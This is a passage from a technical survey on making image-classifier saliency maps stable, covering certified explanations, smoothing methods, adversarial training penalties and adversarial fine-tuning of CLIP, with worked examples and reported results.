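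*Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Renyi Differential Privacy* (2021) derives a tighter bound for a similar smoothed map. With 50 noisy copies for each method, this map's top-k overlap after an attack was about 10 percent higher than Sparsified SmoothGrad's. This attack was also indirect, because it targeted the simple gradient and not the smoothed maps.

### Certificates for single pixels

A guaranteed overlap of 60 percent doesn't identify which 60 percent of the top pixels are safe. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* gives a separate verdict for each pixel. For any map method, one marks the top $K$ percent of pixels in each noisy copy and counts how often each pixel is among them:

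- If the share is above a threshold $t$, the pixel is certified as important.
- If the share is below $1 - t$, the pixel is certified as unimportant.
- Otherwise the method abstains.

The verdicts on the certified pixels hold for every change with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(t)$$

The experiments used $\sigma = 0.15$ and $t = 0.75$, which gives a radius of 0.10. They covered 12 map methods, five ImageNet networks and 100 images that networks classified with high confidence, with 100 noisy copies per image.

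For maps computed at the input layer, the simple gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation had almost no certified pixels. RISE had the most, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). RISE covers the image with many random masks, records how the output changes, and combines the masks into a map, so it already does a lot of averaging.

When the maps came from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, the simple gradient and Guided Backpropagation had the highest share of certified pixels, but their maps had become a nearly constant grid pattern. In a test with four photographs of different classes in one picture, these maps identified the right photograph no better than chance. A map can therefore have certified stability or a high stability score and still be useless.

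The share of certified pixels should also be compared with the share that random maps would get. If a method drew a random map for each noisy copy, at $K = 10$ every pixel would be outside the top group in 90 percent of the copies, which is above the threshold. With enough copies, the procedure would certify the whole image as unimportant. At $K = 30$, every pixel would be outside the top group in only 70 percent of the copies, and the procedure would abstain everywhere. For a small $K$, the share of pixels certified as important is therefore more informative than the total share certified.

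RISE and LRP had the best balance of certified pixels, localisation and faithfulness. Deleting their certified top pixels caused the steepest drop in the network's confidence among the input-layer maps. On the vision transformer, where the experiments did not include LRP, only RISE kept this balance.

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) smooths the map, measures the ratio of the map's change to the input's change, and sets a limit on that ratio with conformal prediction, a method that calibrates a threshold on sample data. With 99 calibration images, the 95th smallest ratio is an upper limit that a new image from the same source will stay within with at least 95 percent probability. This method requires no constants derived from the network's weights. But an attacker's images don't come from the same source as the calibration images, so a limit calibrated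 on ordinary changes wouldn't apply to them.

The same paper proves that a reliable and a compromised model can have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage but different explanation certificates. *Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the idea of abstaining on unstable parts to circuits, the groups of components inside a network that carry out a task. It certifies the circuits against edits to the data used to find them. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists certified maps and explicit limits on how fast a map can change as open problems.

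### Smoothing without averaging over noise

MoreauGrad replaces random noise with an optimisation. Zhang and Farnia (2023), in *MoreauGrad*, start from a smoothed version of the class score called the Moreau envelope:

$$S^{\rho}(x) = \min_{\tilde{x}}\ \Big( S(\tilde{x}) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2^2 \Big)$$

(Here $\rho$ sets the amount of smoothing, not an attack budget.) The search is for an image $\tilde{x}^*$ that lowers the class score while staying close to $x$. The map is then $(x - \tilde{x}^*)/\rho$, the gradient of the envelope.

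The slope of $S(x) = |x|$ jumps from $-1$ to 1 at zero. With $\rho = 0.1$, the slope of the envelope is $x/0.1$ for $x$ between $-0.1$ and 0.1, so it rises from $-0.1$ at $x = -0.01$ to 0.1 at $x = 0.01$.

The method has a guarantee of its own. Suppose $\lambda$ limits how sharply the score can curve downwards, and $\rho$ is below $1/\lambda$. An L2 change of size $\epsilon$ then moves the map by at most

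$$\frac{\epsilon}{\min(\rho,\ 1/\lambda - \rho)}$$

The bound is lowest at $\rho = 1/(2\lambda)$, where it equals $2\lambda\epsilon$. A ReLU network can have downward kinks, and then no finite $\lambda$ exists. Zhang and Farnia address this by first blurring the score with Gaussian noise, which brings back some of the averaging that the method was meant to replace. They also propose a sparse version that sets small scores to zero.

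Ye and Farnia included MoreauGrad in their comparison of networks trained on separate data. Its SSIM was 0.621, far above SmoothGrad's 0.227, but its IoU was 0.118 and SmoothGrad's was 0.122, so the two methods' top pixels were about equally stable. The gap in SSIM may come mostly from texture or blank areas. Adding Gaussian smoothing to MoreauGrad raised its SSIM to 0.785 and its IoU to 0.156.

Another approach averages gradients over neighbouring pixels. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, divide the image into super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar colour, and give each pixel the average gradient of its patch. This requires only one network and little extra computation.

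Averaging within fixed patches never increases the L2 distance between two maps. For example, if two networks give the four pixels of a patch the scores $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 3)$, the squared distance is 20. After averaging, both maps are $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and the distance is zero, but neither map shows which pixel its network relied on. If the noise in different pixels is independent, averaging over ten pixels reduces its standard deviation by a factor of about 3.2.

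Gong and colleagues compared ResNet-18s trained on separate parts of CIFAR-10 and two EfficientNet-B0s for ImageNet from different software packages. Super-pixels raised SSIM substantially, and the resulting maps were more stable than those from LIME, XRAI and Score-CAM, which also score regions. The group reports the scores in charts.

The patches themselves may account for some of these gains. As with XRAI, maps from any two networks share patch borders, which raises SSIM. MeGe, the measure of agreement between networks described earlier, also rose on CIFAR-10, but with L2 distance and fixed patches it can't fall, because averaging never increases the distance. A comparison with a randomly initialised network would show how much similarity the patches create by themselves. Top-k overlap also requires breaking ties at random, since all pixels in a patch have the same score.

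None of these methods changes the network. One can also smooth the feature maps inside it during training, as Bhusal and colleagues do.

### Choosing the amount of noise

Smilkov and colleagues recommended a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range after judging maps by eye, and noted that the best level depends on the image. Ye and Farnia suggest choosing $\sigma$ by purpose, giving more weight to fidelity when debugging and to stability when learning about the data.

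Someone debugging one network should start with the unsmoothed map and add as little noise as possible. SmoothGrad describes how the network behaves on noisy copies of an image, which may be quite different from how it behaves on the original. In the experiment by Kiourti and colleagues, Gaussian noise of only 0.04 made a network misclassify nearly all the copies, so a SmoothGrad map at $\sigma = 0.15$ would mostly average gradients from misclassified images. A sensible upper limit is the noise level at which nearly all copies keep the predicted class and a similar score. The report should include how similar the smoothed and unsmoothed maps are.

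**Learning about the data.** Here retraining stability can guide the choice. Ye and Farnia trained ten networks on separate parts of ImageNet and varied $\sigma$ from 0 to 30 percent of the pixel range. The variance between networks fell as $\sigma$ rose, while the distance from the unsmoothed maps grew. One can repeat this on a smaller scale:

1. Train several networks and set aside some images for choosing $\sigma$.
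2. For each noise level, compute the top-k overlap between networks, and correct it with maps of different images.
3. Compute the fidelity to the unsmoothed maps as well.
4. Choose the lowest $\sigma$ beyond which the corrected overlap hardly rises.
5. Report the final scores on other images.

If the overlap stays low at every noise level, the networks probably rely on different pixels, and averaging over networks is the better remedy. The two kinds of averaging can also be combined.

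Certifying a map against a larger attack requires a larger $\sigma$. With a threshold of 0.75, the pixel-level method needs a $\sigma$ of about 1.5 times the L2 radius, which is feasible for a radius of 0.10. But changing every pixel value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 8 levels has an L2 size of 12.2 when pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1. Certifying against that change would take noise with a standard deviation of 18 times the pixel range.

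## Making maps more stable by changing how the network is trained

Smoothing changes the map and leaves the network alone. One can also do the opposite and train the network so that its plain simple gradient varies less. The usual way is adversarial training, which researchers developed to protect predictions, not maps. It trains the network on altered images that raise the loss $\ell$ as much as a small budget allows:

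$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

At each training step, the program computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel value, makes a small change to the image to raise the loss, and updates the weights on the changed image. The fast version of this attack moves every pixel value once, by $\epsilon$, in the direction of its derivative's sign. The slower version takes several small steps, much like an attack on a saliency map, but it tries to increase the loss rather than the change in the map.

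### Why an L-infinity budget acts like an L1 penalty

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For a small change,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

As with an L-infinity map attack, the sum is largest when every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its derivative's sign. Each value then adds $\epsilon|g_i|$ to the loss, and

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

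With $g = (3, -1, 0.5)$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the worst change is $(0.01, -0.01, 0.01)$, which raises the loss by 0.045. So to first order, adversarial training is ordinary training plus a penalty on the sum of the absolute derivatives.

Gong and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on norm-regularized adversarial training, use this argument to connect the training to the saliency map. With the usual cross-entropy loss, $g = -\nabla p_y / p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. Once the network fits a training image well, $p_y$ is close to 1 and $g$ is nearly the simple gradient of the probability with its sign reversed. (Their formula multiplies by $p_y$ instead of dividing, which makes no difference at $p_y = 1$.)

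An L1 penalty favours maps with a few large scores and the rest near zero. Suppose a linear classifier has to reach a score of 2 on an image with pixels $(1.0, 0.8)$. The weights with the smallest L1 norm are $(2, 0)$, which use only the stronger pixel. A penalty on the squared L2 norm would give about $(1.22, 0.98)$, which uses both.

But a sparse map can still be unstable. In the earlier example, where the score is the larger of two pixels, the map is as sparse as possible and still flips. The gain in input stability probably comes from the part of the loss that the first-order formula leaves out. Gong and colleagues show that the formula's error is at most $\lambda\|\delta\|_2^2/2$, where $\lambda$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity change of $\epsilon$ can have an L2 size of $388\epsilon$, so this error can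 be large even when $\epsilon$ is small. To keep its loss low throughout the neighbourhood, a network usually needs low curvature there, which makes the gradient turn more slowly.

The first-order argument covers one image at a time. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result about the trained network as a whole. It concerns ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes. As the training set and the layer grow and the budget shrinks at a suitable rate, training approaches a classifier that is as accurate as possible and, among those, minimises

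$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\, d\mu(x) + \alpha\,[f]$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $\mu$ is the distribution of the images, and $[f]$ measures the size of the weights that $f$ needs. Their training objective is identical to adversarial training only for particular loss functions, and the proof doesn't cover deep networks.

Lunk and colleagues also ran experiments on deep networks, using CIFAR-10 and five seeds per setting. Adversarial training with even a small L-infinity budget lowered the L1 norm of the gradients and made them sparser, at nearly the same accuracy. As the theory predicts, training with an L2 budget did not make them sparser. The scores were rarely exactly zero, only very small. The five seeds gave almost the same degree of sparsity, but Lunk and colleagues did not check whether the maps from different seeds highlighted the same pixels.

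### Group-norm and elastic-net versions

Gong and colleagues turn the argument around, choosing the penalty they want on the gradient and working out which attack produces it. They replace the fixed budget by a cost $h(\delta)$ that the attack has to pay. To first order, the attack then adds

$$h^\star(g) = \max_\delta\ \big(g \cdot \delta - h(\delta)\big)$$

to the loss. This function is called the convex conjugate of $h$, and for convex penalties the conjugate of $h^\star$ is $h$ again, so one can start from either.

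| Penalty on the gradient | What the attack may do | One-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| L1 norm: $\epsilon\lVert g\rVert_1$ | Change each value by at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ |
| Group norm: $\epsilon\sum_j \lVert g_{S_j}\rVert_2$ | Change each patch $S_j$ by an L2 size of at most $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon\, g_{S_j}/\lVert g_{S_j}\rVert_2$ in each patch |
| Elastic net: $\epsilon_1\lVert g\rVert_1 + \epsilon_2\lVert g\rVert_2^2$ | Change each value by $\epsilon_1$ for free, and further at a quadratic cost | $\epsilon_1\,\mathrm{sign}(g) + 2\epsilon_2\, g$ |

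The group norm favours maps whose high scores are close together. For example, if four pixels are split into two patches of two, the gradients $(3, 4, 0, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 4, 0)$ both have an L1 norm of 7, but their group norms are 5 and 7. The penalty is lower for the first because one patch contains both high scores.

The elastic net matters most for retraining. In the earlier linear example, two seeds led to the weights $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, which predict equally well on images whose two pixels are equal. The L1 norm is 2 for both, and also for $(1, 1)$, so an L1 penalty does not favour any of them. The squared L2 norm is 4 for the first two but 2 for $(1, 1)$, so training with the elastic net moves towards $(1, 1)$ from any seed. The two maps then no longer conflict, and the predictions on such images stay the same. In a deep network the loss has many local minima, so the penalty can make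 agreement more likely but cannot guarantee it.

### An experiment with both kinds of stability

Gong and colleagues tested both kinds of stability with both measures of similarity. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network, on the 9,469 training images of Imagenette. The table shows some of their settings, all with the one-step attack. The Gini index is 0 if all pixels have the same score and close to 100 percent if one pixel has nearly all of the total score. DiffROAR measures how useful the highlighted pixels are. To compute it, one makes two copies of the images, removes the highest-scored pixels from one copy and the lowest-scored from the other, trains new networks on each, and compares their accuracy.

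| Training | Accuracy (%) | Gini (%) | DiffROAR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.04 | 46.53 | 1.81 |
| L1, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 90.46 | 56.73 | 2.95 |
| L1, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 84.13 | 62.04 | 2.12 |
| L1, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 78.85 | 65.53 | 1.97 |
| Group norm, $\epsilon = 0.10$ | 86.83 | 50.07 | 2.57 |
| Group norm, $\epsilon = 1.00$ | 83.80 | 52.70 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 87.67 | 57.35 | 3.24 |
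| Elastic net, $\epsilon_1 = 0.05$, $\epsilon_2 = 0.05$ | 84.69 | 61.84 | 2.11 |

The weakest L1 penalty did not reduce accuracy, and the strongest reduced it by about ten percentage points. Stronger penalties made the maps sparser but did not make the highlighted pixels more useful. DiffROAR peaked at weak penalties and fell to 0.40 for the strongest group-norm penalty. The budgets probably apply to standardised pixel values, in which case 0.01 is about half a brightness level and 0.10 is about six levels.

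**Input stability.** They attacked the maps of 500 test images with Levine and colleagues' L2-bounded method, which lowers top-k overlap, and gradually raised the attack budget. With standard training, even weak attacks changed the maps a lot, and SmoothGrad, Sparsified SmoothGrad and MoreauGrad did not prevent this. The simple gradients of the adversarially trained networks were much more stable by both SSIM and top-k overlap. The group-norm and elastic-net versions did slightly better than the L1 version.

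To test stability under retraining, Gong and colleagues trained two networks from different seeds and, for one of them, swapped 1,000 of the training images, about 10 percent, for test images. They then compared the two networks' maps for 500 images that neither had seen in training. Adversarial training again raised both scores by more than the smoothing methods did, and the elastic net did best. Gong and colleagues attribute this to the squared term, which makes the training objective smoother and so less sensitive to the exact training data. The linear example suggests that the squared term may also help by spreading importance over equally useful pixels.

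In the retraining test, blank windows gave Sparsified SmoothGrad a high SSIM even though its top-k overlap was low. Gong and colleagues conclude that its maps look alike because they are mostly blank, while the highlighted regions differ.

Their top-k overlap can have a different chance level for each method, because $k$ is 40 percent of the pixels with non-zero scores. Simple gradients are rarely exactly zero, so two unrelated maps would have an overlap of about 0.40 by chance. If Sparsified SmoothGrad leaves only a tenth of the pixels above zero, its $k$ is 4 percent of the map and its chance level could be as low as 0.04. This may explain part of its low overlap. The paper gives the stability scores only in charts and includes no comparison of different images.

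The retraining test mixes the effects of the seed and the data. It also compares only one pair of networks for each kind of training, so another pair might rank the elastic net and the L1 version differently. The large gap between standard and adversarial training is more likely to recur with other pairs than the small gaps between the penalties.

Kamath and colleagues' results on random noise seem to show the opposite, since an adversarially trained ResNet50 kept fewer of its top pixels than an ordinary one. But they used a much smaller $k$ relative to the image. An adversarially trained network might highlight the same broad area of a noisy image but reorder the pixels at the very top. Measuring overlap at several values of $k$ on the same pair of networks would test this.

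### Why not penalise the gradient directly?

If the attack amounts to a penalty on the gradient, one could skip the attack and add the penalty to the loss. Gong and colleagues tried this, but the maps remained noisy, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising such an objective.

Another possible reason is that a network can lower the gradient penalty without changing the relative sizes of its saliency scores. Take a linear classifier with two classes, where the correct class leads by 2 points and the attack can lower this lead by 3. The penalty is 0.36. Multiplying all the weights by five makes the classifier more confident, and the penalty falls to 0.0007 because the loss curve is nearly flat for confident correct predictions. But the attack changes the lead from 2 to $-1$ before the scaling and from 10 to $-5$ after it, so the scaling raises the adversarial loss from 1.3 to 5.0.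 Adversarial training minimizes this loss, so it discourages such scaling.

Gong and colleagues also compared adversarial training with adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Noise made the maps a little cleaner than standard training did, but adversarial training improved them much more.

Gong and colleagues ran two other experiments on what the maps highlight. In the first, they used artificial images with known distinguishing features. The elastic net raised the share of highlighted pixels that belonged to those features from 16 to 31 percent, and the share of the features' pixels that were highlighted from 44 to 66 percent. In the second, they used bird photographs with records of where experts had looked, and penalised the gradient outside those areas. Overlap between the top 5 percent of pixels in the saliency maps and in the gaze maps rose from 33.4 to 50.6 percent, while accuracy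 fell from 67.6 to 65.0 percent. Two networks trained towards the same gaze maps might also agree more with each other, but Gong and colleagues did not test this.

### Adding a blur inside the network

Bhusal and colleagues start from a bound on how much a map can change. They consider a network with a single unit, $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, whose simple gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$. For a nearby image $x'$, the map changes by $H'(w \cdot x') - H'(w \cdot x)$ times $w$. The mean value theorem limits the first factor, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the difference between $w \cdot x'$ and $w \cdot x$. Together they give

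$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \sup_z |H''(z)|\ \|w\|^2\ \|x' - x\|$$

For Integrated Gradients with baseline $u$, the factor in front of $\|x' - x\|$ is

$$\sup_z |H'(z)|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12 \sup_z |H''(z)|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x - u\|$$

So lower curvature and smaller weights both tighten the limit. Doubling the weights makes the bound for the simple gradient four times as large.

Like Ghorbani and colleagues' single-unit model, this model gives a reason to prefer low curvature but can't explain why the top pixels change rank. The bound also doesn't apply to a ReLU unit, because its slope jumps at zero.

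To lower the curvature, Bhusal and colleagues combine adversarial training with a smoothing block after the first layer or residual block. For a stack of feature maps $A$, the block computes

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}(G(A))$$

where $G$ blurs each feature map with a 3 by 3 filter and the convolution mixes the blurred maps with learned weights. The original $A$ remains in the sum, which protects accuracy but also means that the fine detail can still pass through. With suitable weights the block could even sharpen the feature maps.

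The table compares three versions of a network trained on each of three data sets. It gives the results for ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with smoothing, in that order. Output stability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, so lower values are better.

| Images | Accuracy (%) | Gini, simple gradient | Output stability, simple gradient | Output stability, Integrated Gradients |
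|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 0.54 / 0.74 / 0.73 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 0.49 / 0.68 / 0.67 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| Imagenette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.54 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised the SSIM between the maps of clean and noisy images on all three data sets, and smoothing raised it further, most clearly on Imagenette. Sparser maps can have a higher SSIM because more of their windows are blank. That may explain part of the gain on Fashion-MNIST, but less of the gain on Imagenette, where sparsity, as measured by the Gini index, hardly rose.

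Output stability got worse with adversarial training in every comparison, and smoothing recovered part of the loss. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the maps change even though the class scores barely do. However, output stability is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, so this ratio can get worse even when both changes shrink. For example, if adversarial training reduces the relative change in the map from 0.50 to 0.40 and the change in the class scores from 0.20 to 0.10, both are more stable, but the ratio rises from 2.5 to 4.0. Adversarial training is meant to make the class scores change less, so some increase in the ratio is expected. Sparse maps can also raise the ratio, because more of their scores are near zero and the relative change is calculated by dividing by those scores.

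Smoothing with a Gaussian filter lowered the simple gradient's ratio on Imagenette only from 2.88 to 2.77, and training another network might reverse that result. Bhusal and colleagues also tried a filter that takes the plain average of the nine cells, which gave a ratio of 2.52. The two filters are practically the same, because the published formula for the Gaussian's width gives a standard deviation of 34 cells for a 224 by 224 image, and a Gaussian that wide is nearly flat across a 3 by 3 window. Two nearly identical networks thus differ by 0.25, more than twice the improvement from Gaussian smoothing. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the improvement is real.

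The accuracy loss on Imagenette is very large for an attack budget of one brightness level. Accuracy fell by 25.5 points with adversarial training alone and by 29.7 with smoothing added, and the networks still classified only 12 to 14 percent of the images correctly under attack. The weakest L1 penalty of Gong and colleagues did not reduce accuracy on the same data set. The network and the attack details differed, so a study should tune both before concluding that stable maps require such a large loss. The experiment also lacked an ordinarily trained network with the smoothing block, which is needed to measure the effect of smoothing without adversarial training.

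Bhusal and colleagues checked faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and filling them in from their surroundings. A larger resulting drop is better. For simple gradients on Imagenette, the drop was 0.13 with ordinary training, 0.13 with adversarial training and 0.19 with smoothing. But for Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST, the drop shrank from 0.32 with ordinary training to 0.31 with adversarial training and 0.28 with smoothing.

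They also asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate maps of 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked whether the map gave enough information, the students gave average ratings of 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. When asked whether they trusted the classification, they gave averages of 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. In a direct comparison, 58 percent found the smoothed version the easiest to understand. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on both data sets by about ten points, so the students put more trust in the less accurate networks. The ratings are evidence that people like these maps, but a clean picture can also make people trust a network more than they should.

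Bhusal and colleagues used random noise only. They tested neither map attacks nor retraining, and all their networks were convolutional.

### Training on the map itself

Adversarial training targets the loss, and any effect on the map is a by-product. Attribution regularisation adds the change in the map to the training objective. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) does this with Integrated Gradients of the loss, taken from the original image $x$ to a nearby image $\tilde{x}$:

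$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \epsilon} \|\mathrm{IG}(x, \tilde{x})\|_1\Big]$$

The Integrated Gradients scores add up to the difference in loss between the two images, so replacing the L1 norm with a plain sum and setting $\lambda = 1$ turns the objective into ordinary adversarial training. This means that adversarial training misses contributions that cancel out. If one pixel contributes $+5$ and another $-5$, their sum is 0 and the loss hasn't changed, so adversarial training doesn't penalise them. Attribution regularisation does, because their L1 norm is 10.

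Later methods changed what the penalty measures. *FAR* (2020) allows any map method and any measure of dissimilarity, and includes both adversarial training and the objective above as special cases. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) penalises changes more heavily in pixels that started with high scores, which suits readers who look only at the top pixels. Levine and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits to resist attacks on the simple gradient. A stronger penalty made the maps much more stable with little effect on accuracy, although handwritten digits are an easy case.

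Attacking the map at every training step is slow. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) avoids this with R2ET, which penalises a bound on how easily the top features can lose their rank. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (2023) compares R2ET with seven other methods on seven data sets of tables, images and graphs, and finds that its measure of the safety margin between ranks predicts well how stable the top features are. However, R2ET optimises a substitute for that margin, and according to the 2022 paper it doesn't always beat the alternatives.

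Raising the learning rate is the proposal that needs the least extra computation. On a loss surface with curvature $c$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by $1 - \eta c$, so training can't settle where $c$ is above $2/\eta$, and a larger learning rate rules out sharp minima. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* proves, under idealised assumptions, that flatter minima in the weights also mean lower curvature with respect to the image. In its experiments with ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, larger learning rates made gradient maps more stable under attack with almost no extra computation. Training with an explicit curvature penalty gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long. Maps made from a transformer's attention weights often did not benefit. None of this work measured retraining stability,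 and large learning rates could make training runs diverge from each other more.

### CLIP and other large models

Training large models adversarially from scratch takes a lot of computation, so researchers fine-tune existing ones. *Boosting the Visual Interpretability of CLIP via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Gong, Lei and colleagues, 2025) does this with CLIP, which turns images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. For each image, an attack searches for a small change that moves the new network's embedding away from the original network's embedding of the clean image. Training then moves the new network's embedding back toward the original. This requires no labels or captions. The cost function of the attack corresponds to a smoothed L1 penalty on the gradient.

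Fine-tuning for two passes through ImageNet made the Grad-CAM maps far more stable under Gaussian noise. SSIM rose from 0.912 to 0.9999 when the noise had a standard deviation of one brightness level, and from 0.706 to 0.986 at nine levels. Grad-CAM maps often score high anyway because enlarging them makes them smooth, but the enlargement was the same before and after fine-tuning, so it can't explain the whole difference. The test used only random noise, not an adversarial attack, and didn't include a second fine-tuned network.

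The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the kind of image. The table shows accuracy in percent for the ViT-L/14 version. The average covers 13 data sets not used in fine-tuning, including the satellite images.

| Budget in fine-tuning | ImageNet | Average of other data sets | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| 1/255 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 31.6 |
| 2/255 | 74.6 | 67.1 | 24.7 |
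| 4/255 | 70.9 | 61.0 | 18.6 |

With the smallest budget, accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, but accuracy on satellite images fell by half. Testing only on the data used for fine-tuning would not have revealed this drop. Gong, Lei and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on more varied images.

The maps also pointed to the right place more often. The highest-scored pixel lay on the named object in 71 percent of cases for the simple gradient, up from 26 percent, and in 74 percent for Grad-CAM, up from 51 percent. With a linear classifier trained on top of CLIP instead, Grad-CAM stayed at about 33 percent. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) offers related evidence. Starting from random images and following a robust CLIP model's gradients towards the embedding of a target picture produces images that preserve the target's content.

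Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, fine-tune networks to use the same parts of an image after it has been flipped or rotated. They warn that training a network to produce matching Grad-CAM maps for the two images doesn't guarantee this, because the network may still rely on different evidence in each. Their method therefore searches for a small set of image regions that is enough for the network to recognise the class. It then trains the network to select the matching regions, in the same order, in the transformed image.

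For ViT-B/16 on 100 ImageNet classes, this raised the paper's stability score from 0.14 to 0.27 and lowered accuracy by only 0.28 percentage points. Two faithfulness measures based on adding and removing image regions also improved. Because flips and rotations are visible changes, the result doesn't show whether maps become more stable under imperceptible ones. Still, the method is one of the few that test whether the evidence the network uses has become more stable along with the map.

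### Does a stable map of a new network help?

All these methods replace the network. Gong and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't reduce fidelity, since the map is still the unmodified simple gradient, whereas sparsifying an ordinary network's map lowered its score on a pixel-removal test by up to 36 percent. This is true of the new network, but someone who wants to know why the old network mislabelled an image needs a map of the old network. A stable map of its replacement may highlight pixels that the old one never used. Gong, Lei and colleagues say that the original CLIP relied on patterns that people can't make sense of, and that the fine-tuned one relies on patterns that they can. If so, the new maps would leave out the patterns that an engineer debugging the original needs to see.

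The objection is much weaker if the new network also makes the predictions. A hospital choosing which network to use can weigh the stability of the maps against accuracy, and every map then explains the network that made the prediction.

Someone who uses saliency maps to learn about the data doesn't need to explain a particular network, but the training method can still bias the result. In the example with pixels of 1.0 and 0.8, the L1 penalty gives the second pixel a weight of zero under every seed, so the map would be perfectly stable but omit an informative pixel. The elastic net reduces this problem, and comparing its maps with the average map from ordinary networks would show what the penalty removed.

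A study that retrains a network to stabilise its maps should also report how often the old and new networks predict the same class, and how similar their maps are when they do. The networks' accuracies limit how often they can agree. Bhusal and colleagues' Imagenette networks classified 96.3 and 70.8 percent of the images correctly, so they must have predicted different classes for at least a quarter of them.
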